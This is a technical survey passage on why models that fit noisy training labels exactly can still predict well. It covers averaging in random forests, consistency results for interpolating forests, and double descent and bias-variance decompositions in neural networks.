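Minimum-norm regression can fit noisy labels and still predict well only if it spreads the noise over many low-variance directions in the data. A random forest instead relies on averaging. Its trees all fit every training label but make different predictions elsewhere, so their average is smoother between the training points.

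The clearest case is a forest of fully grown trees trained without bootstrapping. For a new input, each tree copies the label of one training point, so it is a nearest-neighbour method with $k=1$, except that the splits determine which training point counts as nearest.

### Trees that agree only at the training points

Suppose there are two training points, $(0,0)$ with label 0 and $(1,1)$ with label 2. A tree can separate them by splitting either $x_1$ or $x_2$ at 0.5. Both splits work equally well, so the algorithm picks one at random. Every tree predicts 0 at the first training input and 2 at the second. At the new input $(0.9,0.2)$, trees that split on $x_1$ predict 2 and trees that split on $x_2$ predict 0, so a forest with equal numbers of both predicts 1. Curth and colleagues (2024) use a similar example to show that averaging changes the prediction only where the training data don't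 determine which split to use.

Now take a forest of ten trees and a new input at which five trees copy the label of training point A, three copy the label of B and two copy the label of C. The weights on the three labels are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the trees stay fixed while the labels vary, noise contributes

$$\sigma^2\,(0.5^2+0.3^2+0.2^2)=0.38\,\sigma^2$$

to the variance of the prediction, compared with $\sigma^2$ for one tree. The forest therefore averages over the equivalent of $1/0.38\approx2.6$ neighbours. At A's own input, all ten trees copy A's label, so the prediction contains all of A's noise.

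The figure 0.38 is also the chance that two trees, drawn at random from the ten with replacement, copy the same label. Forests of any size work the same way. If two independently grown trees copy the same label with probability $q$, the squared weights in a forest of $B$ trees add up on average to

$$q+\frac{1-q}{B}.$$

With $q=0.2$, this is 1 for a single tree, 0.28 for ten trees and 0.20 for 500. Adding trees shrinks only the second term, so after a few hundred trees the variance can fall much further only if the trees differ more from one another.

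The calculation is slightly too favourable because it holds the trees fixed, whereas real trees use the labels to choose their splits. When Curth and colleagues repeatedly drew new labels and refitted the trees, the sum of squared weights ranked forests correctly by variance but underestimated its size.

### How much a forest smooths

The main simulation in that paper had 500 training points, 500 test points and five input variables. The true function was a sum of one term per variable, and the noise variance was 1. Curth and colleagues grew interpolating forests without bootstrapping, varying the number of trees and the share of the variables that each split could choose from. A smaller share makes the trees more random.

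At the training inputs, every forest had exactly 500 effective parameters, the same as a one-nearest-neighbour model. At the test inputs, a single tree also had 500, but forests with more trees had fewer, and making the splits more random reduced the number further. The forests therefore smoothed only at inputs that were not in the training data.

Adding trees lowered the test error or left it unchanged. In forests of 50 trees, the error was lowest when each split considered an intermediate share of the variables, and it rose when the splits became too random. Curth and colleagues compare this to choosing $k$ in nearest neighbours. The classical tradeoff therefore reappears among models that all fit the training data perfectly.

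They then limited the number of leaves per tree, which keeps the forest from interpolating. Forests with 100, 200 and 500 leaves per tree had very different training errors but virtually the same test error, so fitting the remaining noise had almost no effect on test error in this problem. These forests also had fewer effective parameters at the test inputs than at the training inputs, though the gap shrank quickly as the trees became shallower.

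Averaging can help even when the labels contain no noise. In the example with two training points, suppose the true function is $x_1+x_2$, so the true value at $(0.9,0.2)$ is 1.1. A single tree predicts 0 or 2, with a squared error of 1.21 or 0.81, and the forest predicts 1, with a squared error of 0.01. Averaged over the random choice of split, the tree and the forest make the same prediction, so they have the same bias. The whole improvement is therefore a reduction in variance, and this variance comes from the tree-building, not from the labels.

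Curth and colleagues argue that this use of "bias" is incomplete, because no single fully grown tree can predict 1 at that point. They tested this by training 50 copies of each model on the same noise-free data, changing only the random seed, and using the test outcomes to find the best copy. When the splits were random, the best forest had a substantially lower error than the best single tree. Forests can therefore represent useful functions that individual trees cannot.

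When the researchers moved the test inputs further from the training inputs, the same forest also smoothed more, averaging over more neighbours without any retraining. In the noise-free case, its advantage over a single tree was largest at intermediate distances. At very large distances, neither method had much relevant training data to use.

### Whether the perfect fit itself helps

Wyner, Olson and colleagues argued in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (2015) that forests work "not in spite, but because of interpolation". They call the resulting classifier "spiked-smooth". Its predictions change in a small region around a mislabelled point, while the surrounding region keeps the prediction that most of the data support. A less flexible model, such as a straight line, has to shift everywhere to accommodate one bad point.

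One simulation had 400 points spread evenly over a square, with 80 labelled $-1$ and the rest $+1$, regardless of position. The best rule is to predict $+1$ everywhere. One nearest neighbour predicted $+1$ on 79% of the square and a forest of 500 trees on 94%. Where a classifier predicts $-1$, it is wrong 80% of the time instead of 20%, so fitting the noise adds about 12.6 percentage points of error for the nearest neighbour and 3.6 for the forest.

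Pictures of individual trees show that each tree surrounds a mislabelled point with a region of wrong predictions, often a thin strip, and that the strips run in different directions in different trees. A majority vote removes a strip wherever most trees predict correctly. In the ten-tree example, if B's label is wrong, the vote at the new input is still right by seven to three.

Wyner and colleagues found a similar pattern on other problems:

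| Test error, per cent | One nearest neighbour | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes separated by a circle, best possible 10 | 20 | 13 |
| Spoken vowels, original labels | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| Spoken vowels, 100 training labels flipped | 12.6 | 10.0 |

On the circle problem, a single pruned tree had an error of 18% because it was too simple to follow the curve. In 20 dimensions, with 5,000 training points and a fifth of them mislabelled at random, a forest disagreed with the best rule at only one of 10,000 test points.

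These results show that a forest can fit noise with little harm to its predictions, but they don't show that the perfect fit causes its good predictions. One-nearest-neighbour prediction also fits the training data perfectly, and it did worse in every comparison. The two methods differ in how much they average at new inputs.

Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Randomization as Regularization*, also object that most forests do not interpolate. A bootstrap sample of size $n$ misses a given training point with probability $(1-1/n)^n$, which is about 0.368 for large $n$. In a regression forest of fully grown trees, about 63% of the trees therefore predict a training point's own label at its input, and the other 37% predict another point's label. One of their examples has eleven points on a line, with label 1 at the sixth point and label 0 at the others. With many bootstrapped trees, the prediction at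 the sixth point is about 0.65, not 1.

At a training input, the forest's residual is about 0.368 times the error of the trees that were not trained on that point. The forest's squared error on its training data is therefore only about a seventh (0.368² ≈ 0.135) of its squared error on new points. A low training error is normal for a bootstrapped regression forest and is little evidence of how well it predicts.

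Classification forests can interpolate despite the bootstrap, because only a majority of trees need to reproduce a training point's label. With 100 trees, the chance that a given point appears in half of the samples or fewer is about 0.5%, or roughly five points in a training set of 1,000. With 500 trees the chance is negligible. Mentch and Zhou note that software usually fixes the number of trees whatever the sample size, so a perfect fit is not guaranteed for large data sets.

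Their own explanation is that randomness acts as regularisation, and they prove a simple version of this for linear regression. Suppose the input variables are uncorrelated and we average many least-squares models, each using $m$ of the $p$ variables chosen at random. Each coefficient in the average is then $m/p$ times its ordinary least-squares value, because a variable's coefficient is zero in the models that leave it out. With 5 of 20 variables per model, every coefficient shrinks to a quarter, as in ridge regression with a penalty of 3. For trees this is only an analogy, but random splits also limit how strongly any one variable can influence the forest.

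If randomness works like a penalty, it should help most when the data are noisy. Mentch and Zhou compared standard forests with *bagging*, which bootstraps the data but lets every split use all the variables. Forests predicted better when the signal-to-noise ratio was low, but bagging caught up and eventually predicted better as the ratio rose. On 15 real data sets, adding noise to the labels generally increased the forest's advantage. This is hard to explain if forests work because they interpolate, since bagged trees fit their samples just as closely.

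Zhou and Mentch (2021), in *Trees, Forests, Chickens, and Eggs*, tested the role of interpolation more directly. They used 2,000 handwritten digits to predict whether a digit was a 1, and compared single trees with forests of 500. Using a forest reduced prediction error by almost the same amount whether or not they bootstrapped the data, even though bootstrapping kept the regression forest from reaching zero training error. Forests also had much lower error than single trees when each tree had only ten leaves, though these forests still predicted worse than forests of deep trees. The gain therefore comes from averaging, which supports the later finding that double descent in forests reflects a switch from growing one tree to adding more trees.

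Curth and colleagues think the two explanations are compatible, and that the one by Wyner and colleagues is a special case of regularisation by randomness. If tree-building involved no randomness, all the trees would be identical, and averaging them would change nothing. Bootstrapping and random feature selection both make the trees differ. Bootstrapping mainly smooths the predictions at the training inputs, so it reduces in-sample error when labels are noisy. Random feature selection matters more at new inputs, especially when the trees fit the training data perfectly.

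They also replace the classical degrees of freedom, which Mentch and Zhou used, with effective parameters. A single tree and a forest of 500 trees can have the same degrees of freedom but very different test errors, while their effective parameters at new inputs differ.

### Which interpolating forests are consistent

Simulations at a few sample sizes cannot show whether the extra error from fitting noise disappears as the data grow. Arnould, Boyer and Scornet (2022) studied this question in *Is interpolation benign for random forest regression?* for several simplified forests in which each tree is trained on the whole sample.

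The simplest is the *centred forest*, in which each split picks a variable at random and cuts the current cell at its centre, regardless of the data. A tree built this way interpolates only if no two training points share a leaf, which takes far more leaves than points. With 1,000 evenly spread points, even a million leaves would separate all of them in only about 60% of trees. Nearly all of those leaves would be empty and would therefore predict zero.

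Much shallower trees have the same problem. When a tree has as many leaves as training points, a new input lands in an empty leaf about 37% of the time, so the forest's predictions shrink towards zero by about 37%, however much data there is. Arnould and colleagues prove that centred forests this deep are inconsistent unless the true function is zero.

Two repairs restore consistency under different conditions. Averaging only over non-empty leaves works when the labels have no noise, but the proof doesn't extend to noisy labels because it lacks a bound on the variance. Averaging the labels of all the training points that share a leaf with the new input in at least one tree gives consistency with noisy labels when there are more than five input variables. Neither repair gives exact interpolation, because some leaves still contain several points.

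*Median forests* avoid empty leaves by using the training inputs, though not the labels. Each split picks a variable at random and cuts at the median of the points in the cell. After $\log_2 n$ rounds, each leaf holds exactly one point, so the forest interpolates. Arnould and colleagues prove that an infinitely large forest of this kind is consistent when the true function has bounded slopes. The variance in their bound shrinks like

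$$\sigma^2(\log_2 n)^{-(d-1)/2},$$

where $d$ is the number of input variables. The random choice of variables is enough to average out the noise, even though no leaf averages anything.

The shape of the leaves explains both the result and its slow rate. With two variables and 1,024 points, each tree makes ten splits on the way to a leaf. A tree that uses each variable five times has a roughly square leaf around the new input, while one that uses the first variable eight times has a thin strip. Trees with differently shaped leaves tend to copy different labels. If we treat each median as the centre of its cell, the chance that two trees copy the same label is about 0.42. With about a million points there are twenty splits, and the chance falls to about 0.33. A thousand times more data therefore reduces the variance only from $0.42\sigma^2$ to $0.33\sigma^2$. With more variables, the leaves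 can take more shapes and the variance falls faster.

So interpolation is benign here only in the limit of large $n$. The error of median forests with slightly shallower trees shrinks like a power of $n$, which is eventually much faster than any power of $\log n$.

The evidence for Breiman's forests, which use the labels to choose splits, comes mostly from simulation. Arnould and colleagues grew 2,000 full-depth trees without bootstrapping, with a third of the variables available at each split. The forest fit its training data perfectly, and its excess error fell towards zero in every simulated model as the sample grew. A bootstrapped version with one random variable per split behaved similarly but did not fit its training data perfectly.

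They also bounded the average volume of the region where an infinite forest's prediction depends on a single training point. If every possible cut has some chance of being made, this volume is at most about $1/n^{d-1}$ for $n$ points and $d$ variables, or a thousandth of the input space for 1,000 points and two variables. The volume must shrink to zero as $n$ grows for a forest that interpolates noisy data to be consistent. That is not sufficient, because a forest that averaged exactly two points everywhere else would still retain half the noise variance.

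Some interpolating forests do fail in this way. Tang, Garreau and von Luxburg (2018), in *When do random forests fail?*, proved that a forest whose trees are built without using the labels is consistent only if the expected sum of squared weights goes to zero. With one training point per leaf, the chance that two trees copy the same label must therefore go to zero.

Trees that are good at finding nearest neighbours violate this condition. Suppose each leaf holds at most $m$ points and a new input shares its leaf with its true nearest neighbour with probability at least $a$. That neighbour then receives an average weight of at least $a/m$, so the squared weights sum to at least $(a/m)^2$ on average. With one point per leaf and $a=0.5$, the noise adds at least $0.25\sigma^2$ to the error at any sample size. *Random projection trees*, which split along random directions instead of single variables,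 are good at finding nearest neighbours if they are deep and trained on all the data.

Random splits are therefore not enough if the trees keep using the same neighbours. Tang and colleagues also prove that forests of fully grown trees are inconsistent when the leaves shrink in every direction in proportion to the spacing between points. This does not contradict the consistency result for median forests, because nobody has shown that median forests meet this condition. The calculation with two variables suggests that they do not, because the share of trees with compact leaves falls as the number of splits grows.

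Training each tree on only part of the data can make the trees differ more. Tang and colleagues expect moderate subsampling to restore consistency in their examples, but they did not prove it. Too much subsampling fails because it leaves a bias that more data doesn't remove. If every tree is trained on only 50 points, the label it copies comes from about as far away with a million observations as with a thousand.

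The strongest guarantees for forests close to Breiman's apply when each tree is trained on a subsample of the data. *Consistency of random forests* (2014) proves consistency with one observation per leaf when the subsample is a vanishing share of the data. *On the asymptotics of random forests* (2014) gives a similar result for forests that split at quantiles of the data. In both cases each tree fits its own subsample perfectly, but as the dataset grows, a given training point appears in a shrinking share of the trees, so the forest as a whole moves further from fitting the training data perfectly.

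### When shallower trees do better

The disagreement between a deep forest's trees limits how many neighbours it averages over, and that number may not suit the noise level. If the signal variance is $0.05\sigma^2$, predicting the overall mean has an excess error of only $0.05\sigma^2$, plus the small error in estimating the mean. A forest has to average over more than 20 effective neighbours before noise alone adds less error than that.

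Zhou and Mentch varied tree depth in simulated linear problems with signal-to-noise ratios from 0.05 to 6. One setting had 100 observations and ten variables, five of them relevant. At ratios of 0.05 and 0.14, forests of shallow trees predicted best, and error rose with depth before levelling off. At 0.42 and 2.07, error fell with depth and then levelled off. With 500 observations and 100 variables, deep trees became preferable at a lower ratio. Results were more erratic with 1,000 variables and 100 observations or fewer, though the larger samples still showed the same trend.

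A ratio of 0.14 means that even the true function explains only about 12% of the variation in the labels. Ratios this low are common in predictions of individual behaviour or long-term health. The simulation by Curth and colleagues, in which 100, 200 and 500 leaves gave nearly equal errors, had a ratio of about 6. That is at the top of Zhou and Mentch's range, where their results also give little reason to limit depth.

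These forests used the usual bootstrap, so they did not fit the training data exactly even at full depth. The comparison therefore shows that fitting noise closely can do harm before a forest reaches zero training error. The comparison also explains some conflicting advice. Breiman used pruned trees when he introduced bagging in 1996 but in 2001 advised growing random forest trees to their maximum size. Zhou and Mentch suspect that practitioners often see no benefit from limiting depth because bootstrapping and random splits already regularise the forest enough.

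Tuning the depth seems to do little harm to accuracy even when it doesn't improve it. *Impact of subsampling and pruning on random forests* (2016) found that forests with a well-chosen number of leaves performed about as well as standard ones. In two of its simulated models, trees with $0.3n$ leaves did at least as well as the standard forest. The main drawback is the extra computation needed to choose the number of leaves.

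### Probabilities near the training points

Many users want the probability of a class rather than only the most likely class. The usual estimate is the share of trees that vote for the class, but this share can be far from the true probability even when the majority vote is right.

Suppose every patient in some region of the inputs has a true recovery chance of 0.8. A fully grown forest without bootstrapping estimates 1 for every training patient who recovered and 0 for every one who did not. With bootstrapping, 63% of the trees copy the patient's own outcome, and the rest copy another patient's, which is a recovery about 80% of the time. The estimate is about 0.93 for a patient who recovered and 0.29 for one who did not. A future patient with nearly the same record as a training patient would get a similar estimate, although the true chance is 0.8.

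Probability estimates further from the training points are less extreme but can still be poor. With 2.6 effective neighbours and the trees held fixed, an estimate of a probability of 0.8 has a standard deviation of about 0.25. Poor probability estimates need not affect classification. *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities* (2018) describes a simulated forest with extremely poor probability estimates and the lowest possible error rate. It also notes that forests tend to give good probability estimates in practice, perhaps after *calibration*, which adjusts the estimates to match observed frequencies.

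Larger leaves reduce the problem. If each leaf holds ten observations, a patient's own outcome has a weight of only about 0.1 at that patient's input, and the two estimates become about 0.82 and 0.72, much closer to the true 0.8.

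## How neural networks fit noisy training data

Averaging the trees in a random forest smooths its predictions at new inputs, because the trees agree only at the training points. A neural network is a single function with nothing to average, and no exact formula expresses its prediction as a weighted sum of the training labels. To test whether the noise a network fits also affects its predictions only near the training points, researchers have either approximated the weights in such a sum or trained many copies of a network and measured how much their predictions vary.

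### A trained network as an approximate smoother

Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, recover the weights by following a network through training. Each step changes the parameters $\theta$ a little, which moves the prediction at any input $x$ by roughly the gradient times the change:

$$f_t(x)-f_{t-1}(x)\approx\nabla f_{t-1}(x)^\top(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}).$$

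The final prediction is the starting prediction plus all of these changes. Suppose that training uses squared loss and plain gradient descent on all $n$ examples, with learning rate $\eta$. Each training point then pushes the parameters in proportion to its current error, so

$$f_t(x)\approx f_{t-1}(x)+\eta\sum_{i=1}^n K_t(x,x_i)\big(y_i-f_{t-1}(x_i)\big),\qquad K_t(x,x_i)=\tfrac1n\nabla f_{t-1}(x)^\top\nabla f_{t-1}(x_i).$$

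The function $K_t$ is the *tangent kernel*. It measures how far a step that corrects the prediction at $x_i$ also moves the prediction at $x$. If the predictions after one step are weighted sums of the labels plus a constant, then so are the predictions after the next. At the end of training,

$$f_T(x)\approx\sum_{i=1}^n s_i(x)\,y_i+c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is what remains of the network's random starting function.

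Suppose two training points each have a kernel value of $K=1$ with themselves and 0 with each other, a new input has kernel values of 0.6 with the first and 0.4 with the second, and the learning rate is $\eta=0.5$. After one step, the prediction at each training input puts a weight of 0.5 on its own label, and the prediction at the new input puts weights of 0.3 and 0.2 on the two labels. After two steps, the weights are 0.75 at the training inputs, and 0.45 and 0.30 at the new input. With more steps, they approach 1 at the training inputs, and 0.6 and 0.4 at the new input. The trained network therefore reproduces the training labels but averages them at the new input, where the squared weights add up to 0.52, compared with 1 at a training input.

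In a real network, the kernel changes during training in a way that depends on the labels $y$. Like a decision tree, the network is a smoother whose weights depend on $y$, so the simple variance formula holds only approximately.

An older approach approximates the network only once, around its starting parameters. This works when the parameters hardly change during training, as in extremely wide networks, but Lavie and colleagues note that networks in practice often operate far from that limit. Jeffares and colleagues compared this approach with the step-by-step approximation on a three-layer network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits to tell 3s from 5s. At small learning rates, the step-by-step approximation had negligible error, orders of magnitude smaller than that of the older one.

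### Effective parameters for cats and dogs

Jeffares and colleagues used the weights to count a network's effective parameters separately at training and test inputs, as Curth and colleagues had done for trees and linear regression. They repeated an experiment by Belkin and colleagues in which networks with one hidden layer learn to tell cats from dogs. They trained the networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, reduced to 8 by 8 grey pixels, and tested them on another 1,000. The number of hidden units ranged from 1 to 5,000. A network with $H$ hidden units has $66H+1$ trainable weights, so these begin to outnumber the training images at about 15 units.

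Test error showed double descent. The number of effective parameters at the training inputs rose steadily with network size, but at the test inputs it fell once the networks had passed the interpolation threshold. Larger networks therefore fitted their training labels more closely while averaging over more of them at new images, as forests and minimum-norm regression also do.

The analysis also covers *grokking*, in which test error improves long after a network has fitted its training data. One example is a polynomial regression task in which the network's weights grow late in training, and another is a handwritten-digit task in which the network starts from unusually large weights. In both, the gap between effective parameters at the training inputs and at the test inputs widened as the test error fell. With ordinary starting weights, the digit network found a good solution in about 100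 steps instead of 100,000 and used far fewer effective parameters. The same architecture can therefore fit its training data well but predict either well or badly, depending on its starting weights and how long it trains.

This is good evidence that small networks can smooth more at new inputs than at training inputs, but the measure is incomplete. It reflects the spread of the label weights, so it does not capture bias, the objection Patil and colleagues raised against it for linear regression. It also leaves out $c(x)$, which changes with every random start and can add variance.

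The experimental conditions were also narrow. As applied in the paper, the method needs squared loss, a single output and a learning rate small enough for each step to be nearly linear. In the digit experiment, the learning rate had to be cut to a tenth of its original value. The method also required computing a gradient for every training and test example at every step, and one run through all the network sizes took about 36 hours on average. According to the paper, very large networks would probably take too much computation without further approximations.

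Smoothing may also fail for unusual inputs. Boosted trees update their predictions by the same kind of formula as networks, but their kernel weights always lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A network's tangent kernel has no such limit. Jeffares and colleagues tested both methods on tabular data sets, increasing the share of test cases far from the centre of the data. On a housing data set, the network's error grew faster than the trees', and its largest kernel values also grew. In simulations by Curth and colleagues, by contrast, forests averaged over more neighbours as test inputs moved away from the training data.

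### Measured bias and variance as networks widen

Bias and variance can be measured directly by training a network repeatedly on different samples. Neal and coauthors did this in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* and found that both fell as networks became very wide. This held even with only 100 training digits, where one would expect a large network to be most erratic. To get this result, they had to tune the step size for each width, because bias did not fall steadily with a single step size. They also fitted networks to 80 noisy points from a sine curve and plotted 100 learned functions at each of three widths. The functions were more alike at 1,000 hidden units than at 15, and more alike still at 10,000. The image experiments test the effect of noise less well, since the researchers added no wrong labels. They also computed bias against the observed labels,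 so any label noise counts as bias.

Zitong Yang and colleagues studied smaller networks more closely in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*. They trained ResNet34, a standard deep image classifier, on halves of CIFAR-10 with 25,000 images each, and varied its width from an eighth of the usual width to four times the usual width. As width increased, bias fell steadily, as in the textbook account, but variance rose and then fell. They found the same patterns with other architectures and data sets, and pointed out that the plots of Neal and coauthors also show the hump in variance.

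The shape of the error curve depends on whether bias or variance is larger. In most of the experiments, bias was much larger than variance, so error fell with width. Replacing a share of the training labels with random ones increased variance, and its hump became large enough to produce double descent. If variance is larger at every width, error rises and then falls, as it did in training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The relative sizes of bias and variance explain why double descent is hard to find in networks trained on clean images.

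Increasing depth from 18 to 34 to 50 layers gave a more classical result, with lower bias and higher variance, although the variance differed by only about 0.01 and the deeper networks usually predicted better overall. On deliberately corrupted test images, both bias and variance increased, and most of the extra error was bias. All networks in the main experiments used weight decay, so these results describe well-trained wide networks more than the effect of fitting the training data perfectly.

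### Which randomness counts as variance

Yang and colleagues also solved a simplified model, which shows how much the answer depends on definitions. The label is a noiseless linear function of $d$ input variables. The network has $p$ hidden units and a fixed, random first layer, and it is trained on far more examples than there are input variables. Let $g=p/d$, with $g<1$.

Such a network can use only the part of the signal that lies in the $p$ directions its random first layer picks out. On average this part holds a share $g$ of the signal variance, so the error is $1-g$. How this error splits into bias and variance depends on whether the first layer is treated as random or fixed. If it is random, each true coefficient appears in the average prediction at $g$ times its size, so the squared bias is $(1-g)^2$ and the variance is the remaining $g(1-g)$. If it is fixed, the average prediction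 is that network's own prediction, so the whole error is bias.

| Hidden units per input variable, $g$ | Error | Squared bias, averaging over first layers | Variance, averaging over first layers | Squared bias, first layer fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Variance is highest when the network has half as many hidden units as input variables, but the error curve has no peak at that width. If the first layer is held fixed, the variance is zero at every width.

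*Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Adlam and Pennington, 2020) shows further ambiguity in the decomposition. Neal and coauthors split the variance into a part due to the training sample and a part due to optimisation, which includes the random starting weights. They found that as networks widened, the sampling part rose slowly and levelled off, while the optimisation part shrank.

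Suppose, though, that a network's error at some input is $ab$, where $a$ depends on the starting weights and $b$ on the training sample. Each is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so the total variance is 1. For any sample, the average over starting weights is zero, so the split that Neal and coauthors used assigns all of the variance to optimisation and none to the sample. Averaging over samples first would instead assign all of it to the sample. Both calculations are valid, but the variance comes entirely from the interaction between the two factors.

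Adlam and Pennington divide variance into the effects of each source of randomness alone and the effects of their interactions, and prove that only one such division treats all the sources alike. They then calculate every term for random-feature regression, a model whose first layer is random and fixed. Bias never rises with width. At the interpolation threshold, the variance from the sampled inputs alone and the variance from the starting weights alone both stay finite, but the variance from their interaction grows without bound. Double descent therefore occurs even without label noise, which adds another unbounded term and makes the peak larger.

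Averaging the predictions of $k$ networks with different starting weights divides the variance due to those weights, and to their interaction with the training sample, by $k$. The variance due to the sample alone is unchanged. If the interaction contributes 10, the starting weights 0.1 and the sample 0.2, one network has a variance of 10.3 and an average of ten has 1.21. In simulations by Adlam and Pennington, the peak near the threshold shrank as they averaged over more sets of starting weights or more training samples.

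The calculation is consistent with the main finding of Neal and coauthors that total variance falls with width, but it changes how to interpret the parts of that variance. Their sampling term measures the effect of the sample alone, while their optimisation term also includes the interaction, which is the part that peaks at the threshold. Adlam and Pennington proved this for models that learn only their output layer, so the evidence for fully trained networks is experimental.

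### Double descent in size, training time and data

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues ran the broadest experiments, in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). According to OpenAI's summary, also titled *Deep double descent*, double descent appeared in convolutional networks, ResNets and transformers trained without early stopping or regularisation. In the leading example, they trained ResNet18s of different widths on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data), after making 15% of the training labels wrong. Test error peaked where the networks could only just fit the training set.

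"Deep Double Descent" also reports double descent over training time. A large enough network's test error can fall early in training, rise as the network begins to fit the wrong labels, and then fall again if training continues. For some networks, even quadrupling the number of training examples increased the test error.

To unify these results, Nakkiran and colleagues define the *effective model complexity* of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches, on average, nearly zero training error. The procedure includes the architecture, the optimiser and the number of epochs. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) restates their hypothesis that increasing effective complexity should lower test error when that complexity is well below or well above the number of training examples $n$, but may raise or lower test error when it is close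 to $n$.

Suppose a network can fit 20,000 examples after 10 epochs, 50,000 after 100 and 200,000 after 1,000. With $n=50{,}000$, it reaches the interpolation threshold at around 100 epochs, when it can only just fit its training data, so its test error may rise and fall during a single run. If training always stops at 100 epochs, the network is well past the threshold with 10,000 examples but right at it with 50,000, so its test error may be higher with the larger dataset. Wrong labels are harder to fit, so they lower the network's effective complexity (the number of examples it can fit) and move the peak in test error towards larger networks or longer training.

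The hypothesis predicts roughly where test error may rise but not by how much, and it doesn't define precisely how close to $n$ effective complexity must be. Effective complexity also measures only what a procedure can fit, so it can't distinguish two networks that both fit all their training data easily but behave differently between the training points, which is the comparison that matters most for perfect fit.

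Heckel and Yilmaz's 2020 explanation of the effect of training time doesn't involve a threshold. They argued that different parts of a network learn at different speeds, each with its own classical tradeoff. Suppose one part contributes errors of 1, 3 and 3 after 10, 100 and 1,000 epochs, and a slower part contributes 4, 4 and 1. The total error is 5, then 7, then 4, which is double descent. If they are right, choosing learning rates so that both parts reach their lowest error at the same time should remove the rise. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* counts their method of setting learning rates layer by layer among the useful results of research on double descent.

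Label noise affected the peak in test error in much the same way in smaller experiments. When Jeffares and colleagues trained networks to tell 3s from 5s with correct labels, test error never rose as the networks got wider. With 20% of the training labels wrong, the same networks showed double descent.

### What fitted noise costs a network

A second descent shows that a larger network predicts better than one at the peak, but fitting wrong labels may still make the larger network's predictions worse. Mallinar and colleagues studied this effect by measuring a *noise profile*, which shows how the error a method settles at with plenty of data depends on the noise in its training labels.

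Suppose noise flips a fifth of the training labels in a two-class problem where the inputs fully determine the true class. One nearest neighbour, the standard example of tempered overfitting, then ends up misclassifying 20% of correctly labelled test cases, however much data there is. From experiments on synthetic and natural data, Mallinar and colleagues concluded that deep networks used in practice also overfit in a tempered way. They had no theorem for networks like the one for kernel machines, and they left open which conditions determine a network's type of overfitting.

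Tempered overfitting is compatible with double descent, because a very wide network can have much less variance than one at the interpolation threshold even if each wrong label still adds some test error. It is also compatible with the evidence of smoothing at test inputs, because averaging over a few labels reduces the error from noise without removing it.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later work by Wilson tracks *effective dimensionality*, roughly the number of directions in parameter space that the training data pin down. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, it rises with width until the network can interpolate, then falls. Larger networks in the second descent also compress better, which allows a tighter bound on their error. Jeffares and colleagues object that such measures were derived for predictions at the training inputs, so they can't distinguish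 a network's behaviour there from its behaviour at new inputs.

*Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Johannsen, 2026) links the second descent to *flat minima*, solutions where small changes in the weights barely affect the training loss. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, larger networks past the threshold predicted better and had flatter solutions. Training on smaller batches of examples also gave flatter solutions. Between small and large batches, the sharpest curvature differed by a factor of 11.8 and test accuracy by 1.61 percentage points.

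Flatness is an uncertain explanation because different weights can define the same function but differ in flatness. In the model $f(x)=w_1w_2x$ with one training point, $x=1$ and $y=1$, for example, the weights $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$ define the same function and both fit perfectly. The largest curvature of the squared error is 4 at the first solution and about 200 at the second. Flatness may still be a useful sign among networks trained in similar ways, but it is not the same as smoothness of the function between training inputs.

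In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) gave about 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label and trained three fully connected networks for a very long time. By the end, all three had fitted the correct and the wrong labels about equally well.

| Hidden layers | Weights, millions | Epochs | Test loss once the network began to fit wrong labels |
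|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7 | 1,000,000 | Rose |
| 4 | 9.2 | 1,000,000 | Stopped improving |
| 6 | 14.4 | 100,000 | Rose until about epoch 7,000, then fell |

Belkin and colleagues put the threshold at the number of images times the number of classes, which is 500,000 here. All three networks have far more weights than that, but only the largest had a second descent. Having more weights than the threshold and fitting the training data perfectly were therefore not enough to make a network recover from fitting the noise.

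The training curves also show that all three networks learned the correctly labelled images first, in the first 100 to 300 epochs, and only then began to fit the wrong labels. As the largest network fitted the wrong labels, its hidden layers began to respond differently to the two groups. Kubo and colleagues compared, for example, the average response to frog images labelled "frog" with the average response to frog images given another label. The two responses grew less alike during training, most of all in the layers near the output. The network with four hidden layers separated the two groups about as well, and the smallest network separated them less.

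One proposed explanation is that part of the network learns the general pattern while the rest stores the wrong labels. This resembles minimum-norm regression, where a few strong directions carry the signal and many weak ones absorb the noise. In one network, a unit in an early layer became much more active than the others at about the time test loss began its second fall. This unit may compress the input pattern and so free the rest of the network to fit noise, but the evidence for this is mostly the timing. Similarly large activations appeared in the other two networks just before training ended, without a second descent, though one might have followed with more training.

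Kubo and colleagues call the final state of the largest network benign overfitting. Whether it is benign depends on how it compares with the same network at about epoch 100, when it had learned the correct labels but not yet the wrong ones, rather than on how far test loss fell from its peak. Another of their results suggests that the memorised wrong labels do affect predictions on new images. In the two larger networks, correctly classified test images produced internal responses like those of correctly labelled training images, whereas misclassified ones produced responses like those of wrongly labelled training images. This is partly automatic, because responses in layers close to the output have to differ when the predicted class differs. But it is also what one would expect if some test images resemble a wrongly labelled training image closely enough to inherit its error, which would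 make the overfitting tempered rather than benign.

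## Whether restricted fit predicts better than perfect fit

If a network's test loss recovers after it has fitted wrong labels, that is evidence that perfect fit does little harm, but not that restricting the fit would not have helped. People often treat these claims as one, but testing the second requires comparing a perfect fit with the best restricted version of the same method on the same data.

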